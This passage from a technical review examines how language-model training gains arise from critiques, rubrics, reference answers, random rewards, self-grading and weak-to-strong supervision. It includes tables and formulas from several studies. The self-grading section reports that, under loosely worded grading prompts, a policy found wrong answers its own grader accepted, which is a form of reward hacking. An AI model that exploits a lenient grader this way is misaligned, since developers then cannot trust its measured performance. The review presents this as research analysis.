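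A better test would give the teacher information that the student cannot work out, such as the year of an obscure treaty, and then ask the student for it. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier method, in-context editing, that is close to this. A model sampled its own text and learned to match the probabilities it produced when new facts were in its prompt. It could later use those facts without the prompt. So this kind of distillation can transfer knowledge from a teacher's context, at least when that knowledge is a fact that the final test asks for.

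## Critiques, rubrics and reference answers

In self-distillation, the teacher's extra text is usually a solution written before the student's attempt. A grader can instead read the attempt and write a critique of it. How much of the grader's knowledge reaches the student depends on what the critique contains and how the training algorithm uses it.

### From a verdict to a full solution

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with critiques from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The critic saw the problem and the policy's attempt but no reference answer, and wrote at most 200 words. Its critiques gave away very different amounts of the solution:

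- In a logic puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, the policy had assumed without proof that one character was honest. The critique located this mistake and suggested testing assumptions for contradictions, but didn't say who was lying.
- In a problem about a sum of cubes, the policy had used the right method but added wrongly. The critique gave the correct total, 56,841, which was the answer.
- In a maze, the policy had concluded that there was no way through. The critique listed every cell on a path to the destination.

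The same critic, given the same instructions, therefore produced a hint, an answer and a complete solution. Researchers can also fix the kind of feedback in advance. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) distinguishes a bare statement that the solution is incorrect, the same statement with the correct answer added, and a step-by-step evaluation that ends in a verdict.

### Two routes into the weights

A critique in the prompt has no lasting effect unless training changes the weights, and the obvious kind of training can teach the policy to rely on critiques, which it won't have in normal use. This happened when Song and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward both the policy's first answer and a second answer it gave after reading a critique. On the truth-teller puzzles, second answers reached 63.6%, but first answers reached only 35.2%, slightly less than the 37.3% from training without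 critiques.

Their first remedy is to train the first answer on the revisions:

1. The policy answers a prompt $x_0$ eight times.
2. The critic comments on each answer, and the policy writes a revision $y_1$ with its first answer and the critique in view.
3. The algorithm makes good revisions more likely as replies to $x_0$ alone.

The update follows the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y_1)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0)\big],$$

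where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the average reward of the first answers. If two of the eight first answers are right, $b$ is 0.25, so a correct revision gets a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one a weight of −0.25. Using the average reward of the revisions as $b$ would waste the best critiques. If revisions are right 95% of the time, all eight will be right in about two thirds of cases, and every weight will then be zero.

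This method can teach answers that the policy would almost never have tried. Without critiques, the policy got stuck claiming that every maze was impossible. When it received critiques, it wrote correct paths as revisions and learned to give such paths on its first attempt.

The second remedy trains the policy to predict the critique $c_0$ of its own answer $y_0$, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning:

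$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(c_0\mid x_0,y_0)\big].$$

This is supervised fine-tuning with the critic as the teacher, but the policy learns to imitate critiques instead of solutions. Song and colleagues argue that it helps because a critique carries information even when every answer fails. The table shows the accuracy of first answers, which the policy gives without seeing a critique.

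| Test | Untrained | Rewards only | Trained on revisions | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Mazes | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Distances in a grid | 0.1% | 12.5% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

On the grid task, ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers already reached 95.0%, so most of the gain there required neither remedy.

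Both methods can come close to training the policy on demonstrations from the critic. When a critique lists the path through a maze, for example, the policy's revision restates the critic's solution, and training on it is nearly the same as imitating the critic. The critic also had almost thirty times as many parameters as the policy. Song and colleagues didn't test either method with a copy of the policy writing the training critiques, so the size of the transfer gain is unknown.

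### Replacing the critique with a verdict

They did test whether the critique's content mattered, by replacing each critique with the sentence "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect". They compared the two kinds of feedback on the truth-teller puzzles and MATH500, for training on revisions and for ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers. Full critiques gave better first and second answers, except for first answers to the puzzles under ordinary reinforcement learning. Those were about equally good with either kind of feedback, because neither influenced them much.

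Song and colleagues conclude that rich feedback is "critical", but they show the ablation results only as learning curves, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the gain comes from the critique's content. We can estimate a rough upper limit from their scores for training on rewards alone, if we assume that training on revisions made after a bare verdict works at least as well. On the puzzles, training on revisions gained 74.4 points and training on rewards alone gained 31.5, so the critique's content accounts for at most 42.9 points, or 58% of the gain. On MATH500, the same calculation gives at most 2.2 of 17.2 points, or 13%. Critiques may help more on the puzzles because the training and test puzzles come from the same generator, so a correction to one applies to many others.

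A verdict can help a lot even without a critique. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), a study of causal reasoning that involved no training, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 81.8% of its mistakes when told only that it was incorrect, and 89.4% when it also received a critique. But the verdict alone also led it to abandon 30.6% of its correct answers, compared with 6.1% when a critique was included.

Replacing a critique with a verdict removes the error's location, the hints and any solution together. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) separates some of these. It starts from a weakness of on-policy distillation, that the teacher tends to go along with the student's mistakes. When a 4-billion-parameter teacher took over failed attempts at problems it could usually solve, its accuracy was 82% if it took over at the start and 29% if it took over near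 the end. Yet 73 to 81% of the errors it pointed out were real, even in attempts it could rarely continue to a correct answer.

The paper's method, CriticOPD, uses this ability. The teacher sees the correct answer and lists the errors in a failed attempt. The student keeps its text up to the last error and rewrites the rest while seeing the critique. The teacher, also seeing the critique, then scores the rewritten part, and the student learns to produce that part without the critique. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 54.7% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.1% under ordinary on-policy distillation. The table shows single runs with different feedback.

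| Feedback to the student | Average score | Gain over ordinary on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.6% | 4.5 |
| Critique only | 53.7% | 3.6 |
| A general statement that the attempt contains errors | 53.1% | 3.0 |
| Correct answer only | 48.7% | −1.4 |

Two thirds of the gain remained when the student read only a general statement. But the student probably had more information than that statement contained, because the critic still seems to have chosen where the rewriting began, and the student could learn from that roughly where it had gone wrong. Once it knew this, the critique's wording added only 0.6 points, close to the variation between runs.

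Providing only the answer did harm. The paper suggests that the student ended with the given answer without fixing its argument, and so learned to state answers it hadn't derived.

### More knowledge or better placement

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared three training signals for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on hard mathematics problems. One was a right-or-wrong reward. The other two came from on-policy self-distillation, one with a reference solution in the teacher's prompt and the other with a critique.

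The critique came from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, which was given the reference solution. If the policy's answer was wrong, QwQ-32B was instructed to copy the policy's correct steps, replace the first wrong step with a correct one, and continue from there to the final answer. The table gives the best scores during training, from 12 samples per problem.

| Training signal | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority answer |
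|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 56.7% |

The critique was 5.27 points better than the reference solution, which was 10.84 points better than the reward, for a total lead of 16.11 points over the reward. The 10.84 points don't measure the value of the solution alone, because the self-distillation runs also had a teacher in thinking mode, and Kara and Ersoy ran no control without the reference solution.

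The 5.27 points are better evidence about critiques, since only the text in the teacher's prompt changed. Kara and Ersoy attribute them to where in an attempt the teacher raises or lowers token scores. A reference solution usually takes a different route from the policy's attempt, so a teacher that has read it assigns low probability to the policy's wording even where the policy is right. In one fully correct attempt, the reference solution lowered token scores almost everywhere, while the critique raised them. In a wrong attempt, the critique raised the scores of the correct steps and lowered scores sharply after the mistake.

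Small changes in the critic's wording could reverse this pattern, even when its judgment was correct. When the critic approved a correct step without repeating it, the teacher's scores for that step became negative. When the critic quoted a wrong step before correcting it, the scores for the wrong step became positive. Kara and Ersoy suspect that the teacher tends to copy whatever is in its prompt. These are observations of individual attempts, not results of training.

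The grader's own knowledge may also explain more of the gain. QwQ-32B found the mistake and adapted the solution to the policy's approach. The much smaller teacher might not have managed this from the reference solution alone. The critique may therefore contain a lot of new usable information, even if an ideal reader could have found the mistake by comparing the reference solution with the attempt. If no grader at the policy's level could write such critiques, the gain from them would count as transfer.

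CriticOPD gives some support to placement because its critic and teacher are the same model, although the critic was also given the correct answer. The teacher's score per token was higher for a continuation that corrected an error than for one that built on it, by only 0.24 without the critique and by 1.47 with it.

Two more runs would help settle this. In the first, a copy of the starting policy would write the step-by-step critiques from the same reference solutions. If the 5.27 points remained, QwQ-32B's superior knowledge could not have caused them. In the second, QwQ-32B would write a new solution without seeing the policy's attempt. This would keep QwQ-32B's knowledge but remove the alignment with the policy's steps.

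The gap also needs confirmation. The test had only 30 problems, and the 5.27-point difference amounts to 19 more correct answers out of 360, all of which could come from two problems. Kara and Ersoy also used those same problems to pick the best checkpoint for each method, which makes the differences less certain.

### Knowledge in the rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for the grader to check, and a reference answer is an example of a correct response. Both put knowledge in the grader's prompt, so the grader doesn't need to have it already. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion "constitutive" if it includes the facts needed to apply it. For example, it might require the response to say that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding. A "presupposing" criterion would ask only for a scientifically accurate explanation, which the grader would have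 to know already.

Their method builds the rubrics from stronger models' knowledge. Four teacher models answer each question. A model then extracts the main points from their answers and rewrites the question so that its only correct answer is one or two of those points. Qwen3-235B then compares a teacher's response with the policy's and writes criteria for what the policy left out. During training, the grader checks each criterion separately.

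Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with three different graders, keeping the questions and rubrics fixed, to find out how much the grader itself contributed. ArenaHard tests general response quality, and PLawBench tests Chinese legal reasoning.

| Grader during training | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
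| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The smallest grader did as well as the other two. Nearly all of the criteria were constitutive, so the graders mostly had to check whether a response contained a stated fact, and a stronger model has little advantage at that. Graders also agreed with each other more often on constitutive criteria than on presupposing ones, although the comparison included only 59 presupposing criteria.

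A developer trying to attribute a gain could easily misread this result. Qwen3-32B is about the same size as the policy, but the rubrics in its prompt came from much stronger models, so the run with it only resembles type E, where the grader knows no more than the policy. A developer who changed only the grader would wrongly conclude that a stronger model's knowledge added nothing, because the rubrics supplied that knowledge in every run. A run of type E would also need rubrics from a model no stronger than the policy.

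Putting a teacher's knowledge in the rubric was not enough to produce a gain. When Zhang and colleagues wrote the criteria from the teacher's response alone, without comparing it with the policy's, the trained policy scored 71.1 on ArenaHard's hard prompts, compared with 71.0 for the starting policy and 76.5 for the full method. (A different evaluator produced the scores in the table.) As with step-by-step critiques, the teacher's knowledge was more useful when it was applied to what the policy had got wrong or left out.

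### With and without the reference answer

Removing the reference answer from a grader's prompt usually makes its judgments worse, but the effect on the policy varies. *CriticSearch* (2025) trained a policy that answers questions by searching for information over several turns. After each search, a critic was given the full search and the correct answer, and judged each turn. Without the answer, the critic agreed somewhat less with human judgments and the policy did somewhat worse, though still better than one trained only on whether its final answer was right. The completed search evidently gave the critic a good deal of useful information even without the answer.

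A reference answer may also add nothing to a good rubric. *PaperGym* (2026) used on-policy self-distillation to train a policy to write research plans. The policy scored 14.2 for innovation and 10.5 for design when its teacher had a rubric, compared with 13.1 and 9.6 when the teacher had a reference answer. With both, it scored 13.8 and 9.2. This may be because a research question has many good answers, and a single example pulls the policy towards one of them.

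*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* varied the information given to the teacher at test time. For the Gemma 4 models, giving the teacher the correct answer to linguistic puzzles raised the students' final accuracy from 19.5% to 46.3%. On olympiad mathematics, average accuracy over the ten attempts rose only from 42.8% to 47.5%, and giving the teacher the full solution helped no more than giving it the answer. The paper attributes this to the answer helping most when the teacher couldn't have found it alone. It therefore matters whether the teacher passed on an explanation or just the answer.

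### Checking critiques for leaked answers

Leaked answers can spoil training as well as the measurement of a gain. *Bootstrapping Language and Numerical Feedback for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* warns that a policy can memorize solutions when developers reuse text feedback carelessly. The simplest check is to search each critique for the correct answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) checked for leaks in reasoning that one model passes to another. For mathematics, it searched for the answer inside a box or after phrases such as "the answer is". For multiple-choice tests, it used a language model, because the answer is a single letter and a text search would find too many false matches. The researchers compared both detectors with their own labels, then recalculated the results without the leaks.

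A text search misses leaked answers that are written in a different form. In Song and colleagues' maze, the correct answer was "right, down, down, down", but the critique gave the coordinates of the cells, so a search for the answer would have found nothing. A model acting as a judge can catch some of these cases. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) gave a judge the correct answer and a hint, and asked whether the hint stated the answer or anything mathematically equivalent. Methods and partial set-ups didn't count as leaks, so a hint could pass this check and still give away most of the solution.

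*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* defined a leak more broadly, as any confidential information that makes the problem trivial. Its judge found leaks in at most 5% of any teacher's messages. But a student that fails nine times reads nine messages, so at a 5% rate it would have a 37% chance of seeing at least one leak if leaks were independent.

A more direct check is to ask a model to solve the task from the critique without seeing the problem. The starting policy is a good choice because the check is meant to find out what that policy could get from the text. In Song and colleagues' examples, it could probably read off the maze's path and the sum of cubes, but it couldn't say who was lying in the logic puzzle. Repeating the test with critiques of other problems would show how often the policy guesses correctly by luck. This check can miss hints that give away the answer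 only to someone who can see the problem. To measure the effect of such hints, the developer can show the policy the problem with either the critique or a bare verdict, and compare how often it succeeds.

Rubrics should also be checked for criteria that are obvious from the question, because these add no knowledge. *PaperGym* asked a model whether it could infer each criterion from the question alone. To attribute a gain, the model asked should be the policy, since a criterion the policy would never have thought of may be obvious to a stronger model.

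Once a developer has found the leaks, the next step is to repeat the analysis without them. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) did this in a study of how different kinds of feedback help learners revise their work. The main conclusion held, but two of the five significant differences between kinds of feedback were no longer significant. If a policy was trained on the leaking critiques, the developer has to retrain it without them, because those critiques have already affected its weights. A second run should drop the same number of critiques at random from problems of similar difficulty. Otherwise, a fall in the score could come from having less training data.

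## Gains from graders that know no more than the policy

Removing leaked answers reduces the knowledge a grader can pass on to the policy. A stricter test uses a grader with no extra knowledge to pass on, such as a coin flip, a copy of the policy, or a model that is worse at the task. Policies have improved with all three kinds of grader, in some cases almost as much as with the correct answers.

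### Rewards from a coin flip

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. They used GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. Before training, the policy scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows how much it gained in 300 steps with each reward.

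| Reward | What earned it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained policy's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | The most common answer, on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The run with the random reward is type U, the run with the majority vote is type E, and the run with the true labels is type F. The elicitation gain is 21.4 points, the optimization gain 5.7 and the transfer gain 2.0. Almost three quarters of the total gain came from the random reward, which carried no information about the answers. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the transfer gain could easily be zero.

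Shao and colleagues suggest that training on wrong labels could still help because many of the labels were close to the truth, so matching them usually took mostly sound reasoning. An answer also had to be readable to match any label, so even wrong labels rewarded readable answers.

These results did not generalize well to other models. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also gained from wrong labels and format rewards, but OLMo models gained significantly only from true labels, and most Llama models stayed level or got worse under the uninformative rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, true labels clearly outperformed the other rewards on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed the model's score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

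The difference between models seems to depend partly on their existing habits, since training that strengthens a habit helps only if the habit is a good one. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 61% of the time when it did this and 28% of the time when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Starting every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score by 15.0 points, but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

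### How noise could strengthen a habit

Random rewards should push the policy in directions that cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the exception to clipping, a safety feature of GRPO. The algorithm uses each batch of answers for several updates. Let $r$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and let $A$ be the answer's reward relative to its group. For each token, GRPO maximizes

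$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function keeps $r$ between the two limits, and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, good rewards stop pushing it up but bad rewards still push it down. After a fall of more than 20%, only good rewards still have an effect. With random rewards, pushes inside the limits cancel on average, while those outside return the token towards its old probability.

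Random rewards push a token that started at a probability of 50% back up if it falls below 40% and back down if it rises above 60%. They push a token that started at 85% back up if it falls below 68%, but never back down, because a rise of 20% would take it to 102%. Over many updates, this favours whatever the policy was already very likely to write.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model, although some runs still did well by chance. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite with the same model. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, so clipping can't be necessary for the gain. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. A Llama model distilled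 from DeepSeek's R1 also rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, before its training became unstable and its score collapsed.

Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong policies benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If 12 of 16 answers are right, true rewards give the right answers a combined push of $12\times(1-12/16)=3$ units, and random rewards give them zero on average, so the damage is 3 units. With 8 right answers, it is 4 units. This may explain why strong policies train more steadily, but not why they improve, because the average push towards right answers under random rewards is zero however many answers are right.

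### Had the policy seen the test?

A simpler explanation is that Qwen had memorized the test, and training made it better at retrieving the answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any of the problems in LiveMathBench, a test released after the Qwen models.

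Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps of calculation, which no model could have seen. Qwen improved steadily when rewarded for getting close to the right number. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these gains mostly disappeared on the 10-step problems. They conclude that contamination, meaning test problems in the training data, was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

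They also found that the starting score was too low. Qwen's base models do much worse with the official chat template, which marks the user's and the model's turns, than without it. Much of the apparent gain only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it could already reach without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up from the team behind the original experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone gave a 19.4% improvement over the default one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that reinforcement learning should at least beat an untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt. The elicitation gain, $U-B$, therefore depends heavily on the prompt researchers choose for run B. With a better prompt, run B might achieve most of the 21.4-point gain by itself.

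### Random rewards on new problems

Contamination is only part of the explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, repeated the experiment on newly generated word problems, using versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. Neither true nor random rewards helped a version from early pretraining. For the version from the end of pretraining, true rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a starting score of 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. Training soon switched to a smaller, more task-focused dataset, and for the first version saved after the switch, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%.

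The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four of them reached between 59% and 77.5% and produced nearly all of the gain. Across the 12 versions saved during this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three of them.

Mao and colleagues also trained one version on prompts that kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem but replaced the problem itself with random tokens. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run ever scored above 23%. The instruction apparently made the policy write in the style of a mathematical solution, and the random updates sometimes made that style more usable.

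They prove that a reward drawn independently of the answer carries no information about whether the answer is correct. If $R$ is the reward, $C$ the answer's correctness, $X$ the question and $H$ the history of training, then

$$I(R;C\mid H,X)=0.$$

This holds only if nobody uses correctness to choose what to keep. Picking the best of 32 runs by test score uses correctness, and the choice can convey up to 5 bits of information about the test. The average over runs is therefore the fair measure of an elicitation gain, and the best run shows only what the policy could become.

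Another of their experiments suggests that the gain depends on the policy being trained, not only on how many of the answers it trains on are right. They trained two versions of OLMo-2 on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When the answers came from the later version, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points, respectively.

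The cause is still uncertain. The new problems rule out memorized answers, but the later training data may have included many similar problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. To attribute a gain, it is enough to know that random rewards can produce anything from a large loss to a large gain, and that results from one model are a poor guide to results from another.

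### The policy as its own grader

A copy of the policy has no knowledge that the policy lacks, but its grades can still be informative. Self-rewarding training, which Meta researchers introduced in 2024, relies on this. The model writes several answers to each prompt, grades them and trains on the resulting preferences with DPO, and the improved model then starts the next round. Lee and colleagues' same-checkpoint experiment used the same principle with a fixed grader.

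Self-grading works best when checking an answer is easier than producing one. In Countdown, a number puzzle, the player must reach a target such as 19 from the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7. There are 7,680 ways to combine all four numbers with the basic operations, and more that use only some of them, but checking that $(7\times3)-2$ makes 19 takes two steps. If a policy finds a solution in 40% of its attempts, a set of eight attempts will include at least one solution 98% of the time. A reliable checker can pick out that solution, and training can make the policy usually produce solutions like it.

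Simonds and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B as both policy and grader. With a carefully worded grading prompt, the policy improved by about 20% on Countdown, as much as it did when a program checked every answer exactly. With three less explicit prompts, the policy found wrong answers that the grader accepted, and its real performance suffered.

The model also invented its own calculus problems, solved them and graded the solutions. Its score on the MIT Integration Bee exam rose by 8 points to 43%. On a simpler set of integrals with known answers, the grader passed about 10% of wrong answers and failed about 10% of right ones, yet the policy kept improving.

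The effect of such errors depends on how often the policy is right. If half of its answers are right, 90% of the answers that pass are right. If only 5% are right, the figure falls to 32%. Training favours right answers on average in both cases, because a right answer is nine times as likely to pass as a wrong one. The errors become dangerous when they aren't random, because a kind of wrong answer that always passes becomes more common with each update. This happened with the weaker Countdown prompts.

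A grader can take a majority vote over the policy's answers without checking any of them. Suppose the policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. The right answer will win almost every vote among 64 attempts, so training towards the winner can raise accuracy from 40% to nearly 100%. The policy already had the information needed for this gain, spread over many attempts. If the policy instead gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, the same training moves accuracy towards zero.

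### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues (2025) described this kind of self-improvement as sharpening, because training concentrates the policy's probability on the responses it already favours. The simplest version uses the policy's own log-probability as the reward. Putting $r=\log\pi_t$ into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

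With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If one response starts at 40% and two others start at 30% each, the first rises to 47%, 61% and then 83% over three rounds, and the others each fall to about 8%. The formula does not depend on whether a response is correct.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove guarantees for this process. Their results depend on a "policy condition number", which measures how unsure the policy is of its own favourite response $y^*(x)$:

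$$\kappa=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\Big].$$

If the favourite has a probability of 40% on every prompt, $\kappa$ is 2.5. $\kappa$ can be very large for long texts. If each token in a 500-token response has a probability of 99%, the whole response has a probability of 0.66%, so $\kappa$ is about 150.

They show that a single round can fail when $\kappa$ is large. With $n$ training samples and a set $\Pi$ of possible policies, there are hard cases in which the failure rate is at least roughly

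$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_0$ is the condition number at the start. Over repeated rounds, the influence of $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. A policy that starts out unsure can therefore still become consistent.

However, a consistent policy can still be inaccurate. In the single-round theorem, training fails if the trained policy gives its most likely response a probability of 50% or less, so a policy that gives a wrong answer a probability of 99% counts as a success. The theory explains why self-rewarding can stabilise instead of drifting, but accuracy improves only if the policy's most likely responses are right more often than its typical attempts.

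The policy's most probable response also may not contain its most common answer. If the policy reaches a correct answer by a hundred different routes, that answer may easily win a vote even though each route is less probable than a single stock response with a wrong answer. This is a reason to prefer votes over raw probabilities when answers are short enough to compare.

### When confidence is the reward

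Sharpening a policy for too long can lower its scores. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several small Qwen models with three confidence rewards, all of which reduce the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities. Most of the models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, some to below their starting scores. A few runs collapsed into very short responses.

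They sorted the answers that Qwen2.5-3B gave on MATH-500 by whether they were right and whether they were in the required format:

| Training steps | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but its counts add up to 261.) A test that requires the format would show a gain of 28 problems after 20 steps, although the model had two fewer right answers. The early gain came almost entirely from better formatting. By step 40, the model had lost 30 right answers, and the benefit of better formatting was gone.

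Zhang and colleagues link the later decline to a drop in words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. These words tend to appear where entropy is high, so a reward for confidence discourages them. Their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell from 5.4% to 3.4% in 80 steps. The reversed self-distillation runs, which used irrelevant solutions, made such words more common and raised scores. Too little confidence can also hurt, because a model that keeps changing direction may reach its length limit before it answers.

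Starting entropy helped predict which models would gain. Zhang and colleagues averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures that started with an entropy of 0.49 or more improved, while those at 0.44 or below hardly did. Entropy may not be the real cause, though, because instruction tuning also teaches a model to follow the required format, and most of the early gain came from learning to do that. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving throughout. Its specialized training may have made its confident answers more reliable, but its family also shows the strongest signs of contamination.

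### Graders weaker than the policy

A grader can also know less than the policy. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested weak-to-strong generalization by fine-tuning strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models usually did better than the models that labeled their data. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model with an extra loss term that encouraged confidence in its own predictions.

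Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor's score}}.$$

The ceiling is the score that the same strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has gained 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is $12/20$, or 60%. A student that copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would have a PGR of zero.

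The student's 12-point gain over the supervisor can't come from copying the supervisor's answers, because only 60% of those are right. Suppose a weak model labels film reviews as positive or negative and always misreads sarcasm. A strong student that already understands sarcasm may more easily learn to identify positive reviews than to identify positive reviews plus sarcastic ones. It then learns from the labels which question to answer, and uses its own knowledge to answer it.

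If the supervisor's mistakes are random, a student with no prior knowledge can also beat the supervisor, by averaging out the mistakes over many examples and learning the correct rule. The rule then comes from the labels, although no single label is reliable. Beating the supervisor is therefore strong evidence of the student's own knowledge only if the supervisor consistently makes the same kinds of mistakes.

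PGR also measures improvement from the supervisor's score, not from the student's score before training, so it doesn't show how much of a gain training produced. If the strong model in the example could score 70% with a good prompt and no training, the weak labels would have added only 2 points, but the PGR would still be 60%. PGR is also unstable when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%, a one-point error in the student's score changes the PGR by 50 percentage points.

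GPT-4o's success with the Integration Bee problems suggests that grading is easier than labelling for a weak supervisor. Simonds and colleagues found GPT-4o much less sensitive to the wording of the grading prompt than small Qwen graders, and harder to fool. They had no run with perfect grades, so they didn't measure a ceiling. The ceiling can't be above 100%, so GPT-4o's own score of 42% and the policy's final 67% give a performance gap recovered (PGR) of at least $25/58$, or 43%. But the 42% measures how well GPT-4o solves integrals rather than how well it checks solutions.

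### New abilities or more reliable ones

A gain without transfer can still be of two kinds. Training may give the policy new abilities, or it may make existing ones more reliable. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

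$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose an untrained policy has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@100 is almost 100%. After training, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 and pass@100 are both 60%. The trained policy is much more useful for a single attempt, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, they found that training raised pass@1 in mathematics and programming but did not improve performance with many attempts. On this view, even true rewards mostly make the model more reliable at what it could already do. This fits the formula for the optimal policy, which can only reweight outputs the reference model already produces.

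However, real training changes weights that many problems share, so practice on one problem can make a solution to another more likely. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment gives some evidence of this. With correct rewards, Qwen's average score on the new problems rose above the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. They suggest that Qwen learned to combine single steps, which it could already do accurately, into long calculations. Random rewards never produced this result, and Llama didn't reach it even with correct rewards. But a solution with a 1% chance per attempt turns up in only 15% of sets of 16, so the untrained model might have caught up if given several hundred attempts.

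Researchers at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. The trained model beat the starting model at many values of $k$, including on some tasks where the starting model failed at every attempt. Tasks where the starting model was weakest tended to improve most. This is good evidence that the ceiling in the earlier results was not a general limit of reinforcement learning.

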